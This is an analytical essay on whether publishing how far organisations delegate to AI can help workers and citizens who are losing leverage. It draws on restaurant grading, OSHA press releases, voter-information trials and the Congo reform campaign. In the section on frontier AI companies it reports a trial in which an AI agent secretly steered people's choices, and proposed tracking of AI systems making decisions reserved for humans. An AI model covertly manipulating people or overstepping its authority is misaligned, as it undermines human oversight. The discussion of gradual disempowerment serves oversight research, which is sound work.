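# Whether transparency can help groups that are losing economic and political leverage

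## Disclosure, leverage and the argument that information is not enough

Disclosure, or transparency, means making information about an organisation's conduct available to people outside it, by law or by choice. Listed companies publish their profits and debts, food makers print the fat and salt content on the packet, and American factories report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they release. Governments have required disclosure for over a century. In 1906, the United States Congress made food makers label their ingredients accurately. In 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash, it made companies that sell shares to the public reveal their earnings and liabilities. Lawmakers expect people to choose differently when they know more, and organisations to behave better to avoid losing customers, investors or voters.

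Disclosure works only if the organisation needs something from someone who receives the information. Artificial intelligence (AI) may weaken that need. A firm that can run without most of its staff has less reason to fear their anger, however well informed they are. Researchers have nonetheless begun to propose that organisations publish the extent of their "AI delegation", meaning how far they hand work and decisions from people to AI systems. Sceptics can argue that publishing this would not help workers, customers and citizens whose influence is shrinking.

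### A grade in a restaurant window

Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, study "targeted transparency", their term for laws that make companies or agencies publish specific, standardised facts in order to change specific conduct. They distinguish these laws from right-to-know and open-government policies, such as the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which are broader and need not aim at any particular change.

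Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, introduced in the late 1990s, are a simple example of disclosure. An inspector visits each restaurant with a 100-point checklist and deducts points for rodent droppings, re-served food or staff who do not wash their hands. The restaurant must then post its grade, A, B or C, in its window. The restaurant is the discloser, the firm or public body whose conduct becomes known. Diners are the audience, the people who receive the information and might act on it. They are also the affected group, the people whom the conduct harms or weakens, since a dirty kitchen can make them ill. They have leverage, the ability to penalise an organisation or withhold something it needs, because the restaurant depends on their money. Diners who choose a restaurant with an A over one with a C apply a sanction, which can be a punishment or a reward. In other settings, people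 apply sanctions by quitting, striking, boycotting, selling shares, suing or voting.

This is an easy case for disclosure because the audience is also the affected group. If the county instead made restaurants post their cooks' wages, diners would still be the audience, but the affected group would be the cooks, whose pay would depend partly on whether diners cared.

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, rated the grades highly effective, based on a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie. In that study, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-graded restaurants and 0.7% at B-graded ones, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used fuller hospital data and found that the result for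 admissions did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, and nearby counties that never changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, defended their comparison with California as a whole but conceded that the decline is insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. The grades therefore show how diners can reward and punish restaurants, but they are weak evidence that anyone's health improved.

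### The action cycle

Fung and colleagues describe an "action cycle" of six steps that must happen for a disclosure law to change conduct. A legislature creates the duty to disclose (1), and organisations publish new information (2). Users notice it and work out what it means for them (3), and some of them act differently (4). The disclosers then notice the change and calculate what it costs or earns them (5), and they respond (6). In Los Angeles, the county passes the rule, a restaurant posts its hygiene grade, a passer-by reads it and eats next door, and the owner sees takings drop and hires a cleaner.

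The cycle stops if any step fails. Users tend to take up information only if it is valuable to them, reaches them when and where they decide, and is something they can understand. A hygiene grade on a restaurant door does well on all three. Published figures on medical errors did badly, because few patients knew of them, most kept asking their doctors and relatives for advice, and many had little choice of hospital. Some people understand the information and still cannot use it. Labels on hazardous chemicals, for example, did little for workers who had few other job options and little say in their current job.

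Managers and candidates can also miss the signal or be slow to act on it. A candidate may have no way of telling that voters left because of where the campaign money came from. A car maker may see that buyers are avoiding a model that rolls over easily, but it needs three or four years to produce a new design.

Fung and colleagues distinguish effects from effectiveness because even a completed cycle may fail to achieve the policy's aim. Disclosure has effects when it changes what people do, and is effective when that change significantly advances the aim. Shoppers who read nutrition labels and switch to biscuits with fewer calories but plenty of saturated fat have changed their behaviour, but the law was meant to reduce heart disease and cancer. By this standard, Fung and colleagues judged three of eight American systems highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. Restaurant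 grades were among the three highly effective systems, so this assessment now looks slightly too favourable.

The cycle does not always run in order. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. Steps 3 and 4 had not happened, but managers predicted them and expected trouble from customers, regulators or the press. Managers who expect no trouble don't have that reason to act early.

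Disclosure is therefore an indirect tool. A government can use a safety standard or a tax to show a company what it wants, whereas a disclosure law leaves the company free to do as it likes and relies on other people to penalize some choices.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could cause people to lose their leverage without any sudden takeover and without any AI system seeking power. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as these come to need people less.

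Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that large social systems serve human wants tolerably well, and they give two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, which gives people a form of control that nobody designed. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour has made up around 60% of it for over a century, so an economy that ignored what people want, or let its workers starve, would soon fail. Kulveit and colleagues think this second, implicit kind of control is the main reason the systems serve people, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or a state without it.

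AI weakens both economic and political leverage. Firms under competitive pressure delegate to AI whatever it does better or cheaper, and firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind. As wages shrink as a share of income, people have less to spend or withhold. States follow a similar path as they come to rely less on their citizens' taxes, service and consent. People also cannot count on one system to correct another, because companies that grow rich on AI can use the money to influence both law and opinion.

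Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, even better than now, but have less and less say over where resources go. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get land, energy or food, even though the economy looks rich in economic statistics.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the thesis and similar scenarios, which it says all assume that AI will keep improving without interruption. There is also little direct evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes empirical work on AI and human empowerment as limited so far. It examined conversations with AI assistants and found that some users appeared to carry out AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word. This finding concerns individuals and does not show whether citizens or employees are losing influence over institutions.

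Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to fill the gap by measuring human influence in each system:

- In the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP as a category separate from both labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make for the most part by themselves, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the division of wealth between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people.
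- In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content people still create, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems become, and how well AI systems can persuade people, move them or invent ideologies.
- In politics, they would track the complexity of legislation (as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it), the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how far elections and other democratic procedures still influence outcomes.

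They would also watch for feedback between systems, such as AI's part in lobbying. Nobody has established what value of any of these measures would signal a critical loss of influence. A falling human share of decisions could mean that people have lost control or only that they have better tools, and Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell the two apart as an open research question. They present measurement as one of four kinds of response, not as a cure. They expect direct limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they say that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

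### What organisations would publish

The most detailed proposals concern AI companies' own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides delegation to AI into work, review and decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has delegated nearly all of the work, and Claude writes more than 90% of the code that the company adopts. Most review is also delegated. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Fewer decisions have been delegated. Between February and August 2026, the share of research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%, but "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise and approve. People still set the overall direction and decide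 what to release.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report, for each type of research task, how far AI has taken it over, on a scale from 0 to 5. Companies would also report how much computing power AI agents may use at their own discretion, which decisions only a person may authorise, and every case in which an AI system made one of those decisions anyway. To test whether human approval is an effective check, companies would secretly give deliberately flawed AI proposals to the people who sign them off and count how many they reject. There is reason to run this test, because in a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of people's choices were for the option their AI agent was secretly promoting.

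Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, including the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, the share of research spending that goes to computing, and lists of what AI systems may do without human approval. They would report some of these only to governments or auditors, to protect commercial secrets and privacy. Pistillo and colleagues likewise allow for confidential reports to officials. That may be sensible, but employees and citizens would not see those figures themselves and would depend on what officials chose to do with them.

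Outside the AI laboratories, an insurer could publish the share of claims it settles without human involvement, the largest payment its software can refuse without human review, and how many claims handlers it still employs. Some lawmakers have started with a narrower duty to report job losses linked to AI. More general figures are already available. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that people's use of Claude splits about evenly between handing over a task completely and working on it with Claude. Economists can use such an average, but it doesn't identify any employer, so nobody can use it to reward or punish one.

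AI companies currently choose when to publish such numbers and how to define them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that neither company it discusses has proposed a level at which its measures would trigger limits. A rise in the published numbers therefore doesn't require anyone to act.

### The sceptical argument

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) lists the benefits of disclosing how automated systems reach decisions: more accountability, better performance, less bias, and a chance for people to challenge mistakes. A sceptic can accept that each of these sometimes happens and still argue that information is not enough.

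1. Disclosure changes an organisation's conduct only through someone who learns of that conduct and can punish or reward the organisation for it.
2. For the change to help an affected group, that someone must belong to the group or share its interests.
3. AI delegation shrinks what affected groups, and those who share their interests, can withhold.
4. Information does not create new leverage to replace what is lost.

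Therefore publicity about AI delegation leaves disempowerment untouched.

The first premise summarises the action cycle. The second generalises the case of the cooks' wages. The third comes from Kulveit and colleagues, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states bluntly that people who lose economic leverage also lose political and social influence. The sceptic adds the fourth. If a strike would fail, telling the workers so would not make it succeed.

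To check whether the conclusion follows, let *L* be the largest loss that the affected group and its allies can impose on an organisation, and let *g* be what the organisation gains from the conduct that harms the group. By premises 1 and 2, disclosure can help the group only by enabling it and its allies to impose this loss, and an organisation that weighs losses against gains will give way only if *L* is greater than *g*. While *L* is greater than *g*, publicity matters a great deal, because only secrecy protects the organisation. By premise 3, delegation reduces *L*. Once *L* has fallen below *g*, the organisation continues the conduct whether or not anyone knows about it, and by premise 4, publishing the facts does not raise *L* again.

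Suppose a call centre gains 10 million a year by cutting pay. If staff answer every call, a strike would cost it 50 million, so staff who discover the cut can force the company to reverse it. If AI systems answer nine calls in ten, the same strike would cost 5 million, which is less than the company gains from the cut. The company can then disclose both the pay cut and its use of AI without having to reverse either.

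The same reasoning applies to delegation. Publicity could reduce disempowerment by restoring lost leverage, which premise 4 rules out, or by making organisations delegate less. Delegating less is also a change of conduct, with the savings from AI as *g*, so it too requires a large enough *L*.

The argument is valid only if premise 3 means more than its wording suggests. "Shrinks" must mean that leverage falls below what the organisation stands to gain. If leverage merely declines, it follows only that publicity works less often than it used to. "What they can withhold" must also cover every kind of leverage, including lawsuits and votes as well as labour and purchases. The four premises then entail the conclusion, and anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. A critic might dispute premise 1 by pointing to managers who change course out of conscience, with nobody pressing them.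 Premise 2 would fail if investors or regulators who care nothing for the affected group sometimes helped it by accident. Premise 3 would fail if courts and elections kept their force in an economy that needs few workers. Premise 4 would fail if people who learn that thousands of others share their grievance can do together what none of them would have tried alone.

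## How disclosure works through people who can punish or reward

The sceptic's first premise is that disclosure changes an organisation's conduct only through someone who learns of that conduct and can punish or reward the organisation for it. The earlier comparison of *L* with *g* assumed for simplicity that everyone who could impose a loss knew the facts and acted on them. In practice, people miss much of what organisations do, and many who find out do nothing.

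### When publicity changes a decision

Suppose a practice is worth *B* to an organisation, such as the money a warehouse saves by leaving the guards off its machines. Let *p* be the chance that the audience learns of the practice, *a* the share of the audience that then acts, and *S* the cost to the organisation if the whole audience acts. An organisation that cares only about its expected gains and losses keeps the practice if

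*B* > *p* × *a* × *S*

*B* is the quantity earlier called *g*, and *S* is the one earlier called *L*. When *p* and *a* both equal 1, the inequality reduces to the earlier comparison.

Suppose a practice is worth 4 million to an organisation, and half the audience would act if they learned of it. A disclosure law raises the audience's chance of finding out from 10% to 80%. If the whole audience could impose a cost of 20 million, the expected cost of the practice rises from 1 million to 8 million, and the organisation stops. If the whole audience could impose only 3 million, the expected cost also rises eightfold, from 150,000 to 1.2 million, but the organisation continues because the practice is still worth more than that.

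With these numbers, the law changes the outcome only when *S* is between 10 and 80 million. Below 10 million, the practice pays even under disclosure. Above 80 million, a 10% chance of discovery is enough to stop the organisation without any law. Dividing *B* by *p* × *a* gives the lower limit when *p* is the higher probability and the upper limit when *p* is the lower one.

A larger saving from AI raises both limits, which makes disclosure useless to some weak groups and more valuable to some strong ones. If the practice is worth 12 million instead of 4 million, disclosure is decisive when *S* is between 30 and 240 million. Workers who could impose a cost of 20 million no longer benefit from the law. Workers who could impose 100 million now need it, whereas at the smaller saving their employer would not have risked the practice even in secret.

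The model is crude. It assumes that if half the audience acts, the organisation suffers half the cost it would if everyone acted. That is roughly right for shoppers but wrong for pilots, since half of them can ground an airline. The model also treats *a* and *S* as fixed, although publicity might change them. For instance, it might show people how many others are angry or, as with rules on publishing pay, change what each side knows when they bargain. The model is still useful for seeing where a particular disclosure rule succeeded or failed.

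### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence on the premise comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in the United States. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces that had to follow its rules, and the law limits the fines it can impose. In May 2009, its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Each release named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press.

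Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but is more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to negotiate their penalties below it. Johnson counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at each employer's "peers", meaning other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. OSHA had not publicised the peers, so if they improved more after a neighbour's penalty landed just above the cutoff, the likely reason was that their managers had seen what happened to the neighbour and wanted to avoid it themselves.

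Peers of the employers named in press releases did improve. OSHA's offices did not strictly follow the rule for issuing press releases, so calculating the effect takes two steps. The online appendix to Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* shows that a penalty above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points and lowered violations by 0.40 per later inspection of a peer. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, which is a 73% fall from the average of 2.3 among peers of employers below the cutoff.

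The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. The standard error on the 1.7 is 0.64, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of just under a fifth to the removal of every violation. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* includes two checks that make a coincidence unlikely. When Johnson replaced the real cutoff with arbitrary ones, the effect disappeared. And before 2009, when only some regional offices used a $40,000 cutoff, crossing it affected peers only in those regions.

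Johnson's most quoted figure is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. The figure depends heavily on how many workplaces are counted, because an inspection mainly improves the workplace visited, whereas a press release reaches every manager who reads it. It was 40 in the 2017 draft, which counted only peers within 5 kilometres. The effect weakens with distance but extends further than that, and violations still fell by about 30% among workplaces in the same sector within 50 kilometres. Johnson's 2022 slides on *Regulation by Shaming* put the improvement in that wider group at 75% of what OSHA would get by inspecting every workplace in it.

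Some evidence suggests that workers were also physically safer. In the 2017 draft, a penalty above the cutoff led to 47% fewer inspections of peers after accidents that killed a worker or hospitalised at least three. Such accidents are rare, and the estimate is only just statistically significant by the usual standard.

A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him that their clients feared a press release more than a fine, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson teaches. A week after one release described widespread violations at a maker of flavourings, Starbucks stopped buying from it. In that case a customer punished the company, but Johnson's statistical evidence suggests that the pressure comes mostly from workers.

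### Where workers could use the news

If managers improve safety because they expect trouble from workers, press releases should matter more where workers can cause more trouble. Johnson used two rough measures of workers' ability to do so. One is the share of a county's OSHA inspections between 2005 and 2008 that were at unionised workplaces. The other is whether the state has a "right-to-work" law, which lets workers refuse to pay union dues even when a union's agreement covers them, and so tends to weaken unions. The results below, from the appendix, show how violations at peers within 10 kilometres changed when a neighbour's penalty crossed the cutoff.

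| Location | Change in violations per inspection | Standard error | Average violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties with few unionised workplaces | +0.001 | 0.16 | 2.18 |
| Counties with many unionised workplaces | −0.46 | 0.15 | 2.37 |
| Right-to-work states | +0.06 | 0.09 | 1.86 |
| Other states | −0.37 | 0.16 | 2.47 |

A county counts as having many unions here if it is above the median, which in the 2017 draft was only 15% of inspected workplaces. Workplaces did not need a union of their own to improve. Johnson's explanation, an old one in labour economics, is that employers without a union treat workers better when unions are strong nearby because they want to keep unions out.

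The pattern is what the sceptic would predict, and it is hard to attribute to chance. If the groups are independent samples, the gap between the two kinds of county is 0.46 violations (standard error about 0.22), and the gap between the two kinds of state is 0.43 (standard error about 0.18). Each gap is a little more than twice its standard error. The two gaps are not independent evidence, though, because right-to-work states are largely the places with few unions. The estimate for counties with few unions is also imprecise. It is zero with a standard error of 0.16, which is consistent with a real fall of 0.3 violations, about two thirds of the fall in the other counties. The estimate for right-to-work states is more precise and allows a fall of little more than 0.1. When Johnson repeated the analysis with serious accidents, the falls again appeared where unions were strong, but the estimates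 were too noisy to provide much evidence.

The larger difficulty is that the cutoff made the assignment of press releases close to random but did not do the same for union strength. Right-to-work states tend to have other laws that favour employers, and counties with more union members may also have different industries, politics and newspapers. Newspapers matter because Johnson found larger effects where the main local paper served a small area and was therefore more likely to print the story. If union towns more often have such papers, part of the gap reflects a higher *p* rather than workers' power.

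Johnson has good evidence that press releases worked in places with strong unions and found no sign that they worked elsewhere, but he cannot show that the unions caused the difference. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary for general readers, therefore goes too far in reporting that companies made changes only under the threat of union action. The sceptic goes further and concludes that publicity would stop working in a place if its workers lost their power. Nobody has observed this; Johnson compared different places over the same few years and did not follow any of them as its unions declined.

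Workers can also use the news without threatening their employer. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) examines 554 OSHA press releases between 2003 and 2023. It finds that after a release, workers at nearby facilities in the same industry sent OSHA about 15% more tips about safety violations. That comes to less than one extra tip per release for the average county and industry, or about 400 in all. OSHA acted on the tips, and the paper attributes 172 more inspections to the releases, along with 845 more recorded violations and a drop in injuries over the following two years.

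Here OSHA supplies the sanction and workers only have to trigger it. Even a worker the company could easily replace can bring in an inspector, if she is willing to risk retaliation. Again the effect appeared in states with high union membership, and Heese and Leonelli think this is because unions make workers less afraid of retaliation. In the model, the union raises *a*, the share who act, and OSHA's powers largely determine *S*. Workers also had to hear the news and know how to act on it. Tips rose only after releases that news outlets covered, and mainly after those that mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme. The rise was gone after about six months, but the peers in Johnson's study were still committing fewer violations in the third year, so tips cannot fully explain his findings.

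All these effects require OSHA to keep publishing. The trade magazine ENR reported that OSHA stopped issuing enforcement press releases early in the first Trump administration. The releases stopped again in 2025. *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (Humber, 2025) noted in February that none had appeared since 16 January. By August 2026, OSHA's *News Releases* again included employers' violations, such as those of a Pennsylvania brick maker facing $496,000 in proposed fines for exposing workers to silica dust. When an agency can choose whether to publicize violations, a new administration can lower *p* again without changing any law.

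### Voters who could punish and did not

An audience may have a powerful sanction and not use it. Voters can end a politician's career, so *S* is enormous for the politician. If voters lacked only information, telling them how their representatives had performed should change how they vote.

Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, tested the effects of informing voters about incumbents' records in a set of coordinated experiments known as Metaketa I. Independent teams planned seven trials in six countries and completed six: two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. In the two months before an election, each team gave randomly chosen voters a flyer, a text message or a video about the record of the politician or party in office. The information covered how much legislators took part in parliament in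 Benin, irregularities in municipal spending in Brazil, and the quality of public services in Burkina Faso. The teams fixed their shared analysis before seeing any data and promised to publish it whatever the results, which matters because studies in this field that find no effect often go unpublished.

Voters' beliefs about a politician's performance had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual record, so they had plenty to learn. Yet the news they received had no detectable effect on their support for the incumbent. Support rose by 0.36 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.80 to 3.51) among voters who received news worse than they had expected, and by 0.62 points (−1.95 to 3.19) among those who received good news. The campaigns had no clear effect on turnout either.

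These results do not rule out small effects. The trials could reliably detect only changes of at least about 5 votes in every 100, and a shift of 2 would decide some elections. But the results do help to locate the problem, because voters who received the information did not, on average, change their minds about how honest or hard-working their politicians were. Some had not understood the information. In terms of the model, the campaigns raised *p* but left *a* roughly unchanged.

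Three of the teams also gave people the information in public, so that voters would know their neighbours had heard it too. Support for incumbents then rose after good news, mostly because of a large effect in one trial, but did not fall after bad news. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use publicity as a punishment. But the trials measured only how voters reacted to the information, not whether politicians who expect exposure behave better beforehand. That effect may matter, since much of the benefit in Johnson's study came from employers who had never been in a press release.

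Voters can also respond to a disclosure in a way that doesn't punish the official at fault. For *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (2015), Chong, De La O and colleagues sent flyers to every household in 150 randomly chosen voting precincts before Mexico's 2009 municipal elections. The flyers reported what share of a fund for local services the mayor had spent corruptly, according to federal auditors. Another 300 precincts received similar flyers about total spending or spending on the poor, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the corruption figures from the effect of getting a flyer.

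The corruption flyers cut turnout by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 52%. The mayor's party lost votes equal to 0.43% of registered voters, and its challengers lost 0.86%. The challengers had about twice as many votes to begin with, so each side lost about 2.5% of its support. People responded to the information, but the mayor's party kept almost exactly the same share of the votes cast.

Where auditors had found that mayors misspent more than two thirds of the fund, turnout fell by 7 points, but this figure comes from only two of the twelve municipalities. Turnout also fell where corruption was low and barely moved where it was moderate, so the evidence for a steady relationship between corruption and turnout is poor. Chong and colleagues suggest that voters took the flyers as a sign that no politician could be trusted. Voters who think the challenger is just as corrupt have nothing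 to gain by switching. The effects were larger where the challengers were members of the local congress, who have an especially bad reputation in Mexico.

Mexico was also a hard case because mayors could not run for a second term, so voters could punish the party but not the person who had misspent the money. The sanction worked as intended in Brazil, where, as Chong and colleagues recount, mayors did worse in the 2004 election if a government audit had exposed their corruption beforehand than if the audit came afterwards. Citing only the Mexican flyers to argue that publicity backfires would therefore be selective.

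### Voice and teeth

The political scientist Jonathan Fox has tried to explain why results like these vary so much. *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (Fox, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of accountability that campaigners often confuse. Accountability is "soft" when an institution has to answer for what it did, and "hard" when it can also face consequences. Publishing information guarantees neither. Officials may release figures that do not reveal how decisions were made or where the money went, which Fox calls "opaque" transparency. Even "clear" transparency, with reliable facts about who did what, may produce only an explanation or some embarrassment. Embarrassment is unreliable because it works only on people capable of shame.

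His example is American farm subsidies. The data were nominally public but so hard to use that a watchdog group had to invest heavily in making them accessible. The group succeeded and newspapers covered the story, but payments to large agribusinesses then increased. In the model's terms, *p* rose about as much as any campaigner could hope, yet the recipients kept their money, presumably because few of the people the story annoyed could punish anyone for it.

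Fox (2015), in *Social Accountability*, re-examined evaluations of projects that tried to improve public services by informing citizens and giving them a say. He distinguishes tactical projects, which supply information and hope that people will organise and officials will respond, from strategic ones, which also make it easier for people to act together and strengthen the state's ability to respond. He finds the strategic projects more promising, and writes, "Voice needs teeth to have bite – but teeth may not bite without voice." Voice is citizens' ability to speak up, and teeth are the powers of courts, inspectors and other officials to act on what they hear.

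By this standard the flyers and text messages of Metaketa I were tactical. Their failure is therefore strong evidence against providing information on its own, but much weaker evidence against combining it with other measures. OSHA's whistleblowing programme is closer to what Fox recommends. Workers learn from the press release that OSHA punishes violations, they report what they see, and OSHA sends an inspector. The tips reveal violations that inspectors would otherwise miss, but they have an effect only because OSHA can send someone to inspect.

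The strategic projects Fox prefers are much harder to test than the approach he criticises. Researchers can randomise who gets a flyer far more easily than who gets a functioning inspectorate, an organised community and a government willing to listen. When such a package succeeds, it is also hard to tell which part caused the success. Some of the apparent advantage of strategic projects may come from conditions in the places that manage to have them.

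### Managers who change without pressure

Disclosure may work even when nobody can punish the people it exposes. A hospital director who has to publish death rates may discover that patients die more often in her hospital than in others, and fix the problem because, as a doctor, she finds it intolerable. A factory manager may be ashamed to have his neighbours read about his safety record, even if none of them would act on it. If this happens often, the word "only" in the first premise is wrong, and disclosure could still help people who have lost all their leverage.

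Toxic chemical disclosure may have worked through fear of punishment, but the timing also fits another explanation. Some manufacturers promised cuts before the public had seen any figures. They may have foreseen trouble, as Fung and colleagues think. But managers who had to prepare the figures would also have seen their own totals before anyone else, and some may have been shocked, or may have noticed how much they were spending on chemicals that went up the chimney. A government could test this by making some firms publish their figures and others report them only to an internal auditor. If learning the totals is enough, both groups should improve equally, which would mean that the duty to measure is the useful part of the law and publication adds nothing.

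OSHA's press releases give a more direct test. Johnson considers whether a release simply reminds managers that safety matters, much as reminders get people to save more money. Managers in right-to-work states get reminders too, and can presumably feel shame. If conscience explained much of the effect, violations should have fallen in those states as well, and they did not, within a fairly narrow margin of error. This is the best reason to doubt the objection, at least for workplace safety, but it isn't conclusive, because the same confounding that weakens the case for unions applies here. Managers in right-to-work states may have different professional norms, or read fewer newspapers that carry the story.

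Managers might also have learned something about OSHA rather than about themselves, such as which rules it was cracking down on. Johnson tested this by separating the kinds of violation the publicised employer had committed from all other kinds. If peers were learning about OSHA's priorities, they should have fixed mainly the publicised kinds. Each group fell by 0.22 violations per inspection, which Johnson takes as evidence against the idea. But the publicised kinds were less common to begin with, so they fell by about 25% and the others by about 15%. Some learning of this sort therefore seems quite possible. This would not weaken the sceptic's case much, because a manager who fixes a hazard after learning that OSHA fines people for it is still responding to someone who can punish him.

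The model can also include conscience. Let *m* be the most that an organisation's managers would give up, without outside pressure, to end a practice once it is public. The organisation then keeps the practice only if *B* is greater than *p* × *a* × *S* + *m*. In the earlier example of the weak audience, disclosure raised the expected cost to 1.2 million and the practice was worth 4 million, so managers would have to be willing to give up at least 2.8 million to end it. If the practice were worth only 1.5 million, 300,000 would be enough. If savings from AI made it worth 12 million, they would have to give up 10.8 million, while competitors without such scruples kept their savings.

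The sceptic's first premise is therefore too strong. Some managers surely do change course without pressure, and disclosure may well help people with no leverage when an organisation would lose little by giving up a practice. But an organisation that is replacing its workforce with AI would usually lose a lot by stopping. For conduct that is worth a great deal to an organisation, the evidence supports a weaker premise, that disclosure seldom changes anything unless somebody can penalise the organisation. The sceptic can build nearly the same argument on that premise.

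## When the people with power are not the people who are harmed

Under the sceptic's second premise, the people who punish or reward an organisation need not belong to the affected group, as long as they share its interests. Workers whom an employer no longer needs could still gain from publicity if shareholders, customers or a foreign government took up their cause. Campaigners have sought this kind of outside support for more than two centuries, and have sometimes succeeded and sometimes hurt the people they meant to help.

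### The boomerang pattern

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known account of borrowed leverage in their 1998 book *Activists beyond Borders*. They called it the "boomerang" because, as E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises it, a demand goes out from a local group to the wider world and comes back. It has four steps:

1. People try to change what their government or a powerful company does, and the authorities ignore or repress them.
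2. They send testimony, documents or photographs to organisations abroad.
3. Those organisations persuade a foreign government or an international body to take up the case.
4. That government or body puts pressure on the authorities at home, for instance by threatening to withhold aid.

The affected group supplies information to an ally, who uses it to punish the target. For this to work, the target must be vulnerable to pressure. It may need loans, trade or diplomatic recognition, or it may have made public promises that it would be embarrassed to be caught breaking. The ally must also control something the target needs and be willing to withhold it, which usually harms the ally's own interests too. Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns did best when they concerned bodily harm to people the audience saw as innocent, and when it was easy to say who had caused the harm.

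Sikkink (2005), in *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition*, adds that seeking help abroad is easier for some groups than for others. Activists use the boomerang when domestic institutions are closed to them and international ones are open, and they have the least chance when both are closed. At the time, some United Nations bodies let campaign groups attend meetings and submit written material, while the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund had no such arrangements. Groups harmed by a trade rule therefore lacked the international access available to groups harmed by their government's torturers.

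Allies also choose whom to help. Campaign organisations depend on members and donors, and tend to take up the countries and issues those people care about. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that international organisations, rather than local groups, start because they have met an obstacle at the international level. Outsiders have some reason to think they represent local people who asked for their help, but they may start a campaign of their own without any local person having agreed to the plan.

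### The campaign against Leopold's Congo

In 1884 and 1885 the United States and the European powers recognised King Leopold II of Belgium as the ruler of the Congo Free State, and in return he promised free trade and the protection of the inhabitants. The territory belonged to him personally, and the Belgian parliament did not govern it. From the 1890s his officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to gather wild rubber. They held women hostage until the men brought in enough, and soldiers killed or mutilated people in villages that fell short. The Congolese rebelled repeatedly, but they had no vote, no independent court and no other buyer for their rubber.

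Edmund Dene Morel was a young official at Elder Dempster, the Liverpool shipping line that served the Congo. He noticed that ships arrived in Europe full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mainly guns, ammunition and shackles. Because the people in the Congo were receiving almost nothing in exchange for such valuable goods, Morel concluded that they were being forced to work. He left the company and became a full-time campaigner.

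Morel needed witnesses to support his inference. Some were missionaries. Another was Hezekiah Andrew Shanu, a businessman from Lagos living in the Congo, who passed on evidence about the abuse of West African workers. In 1903, after the House of Commons debated the matter, the British government sent its consul, Roger Casement, to investigate. He travelled upriver, took down what villagers told him, and wrote a report that Britain published in 1904. Morel and Casement founded the Congo Reform Association the same year with the preacher Henry Grattan Guinness. It held public meetings across Britain, where missionaries showed photographs of children with severed hands. Leopold appointed his own commission of inquiry, probably expecting it to clear him, but in November 1905 it confirmed much of what Casement had found.

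The campaign's supporters had mixed motives. Many were appalled, and Protestant churches had missionaries in the Congo whose word they trusted. Liverpool merchants wanted to buy rubber there, but Leopold's monopolies shut them out. British newspapers had also disliked his regime since 1895, when one of his officers hanged Charles Stokes, a trader from Ireland, without a proper trial. The merchants happened to share an interest with the Congolese, because merchants can only buy rubber from people who are free to sell it. If they had owned shares in Leopold's companies, they would have had a reason to keep quiet about the same facts.

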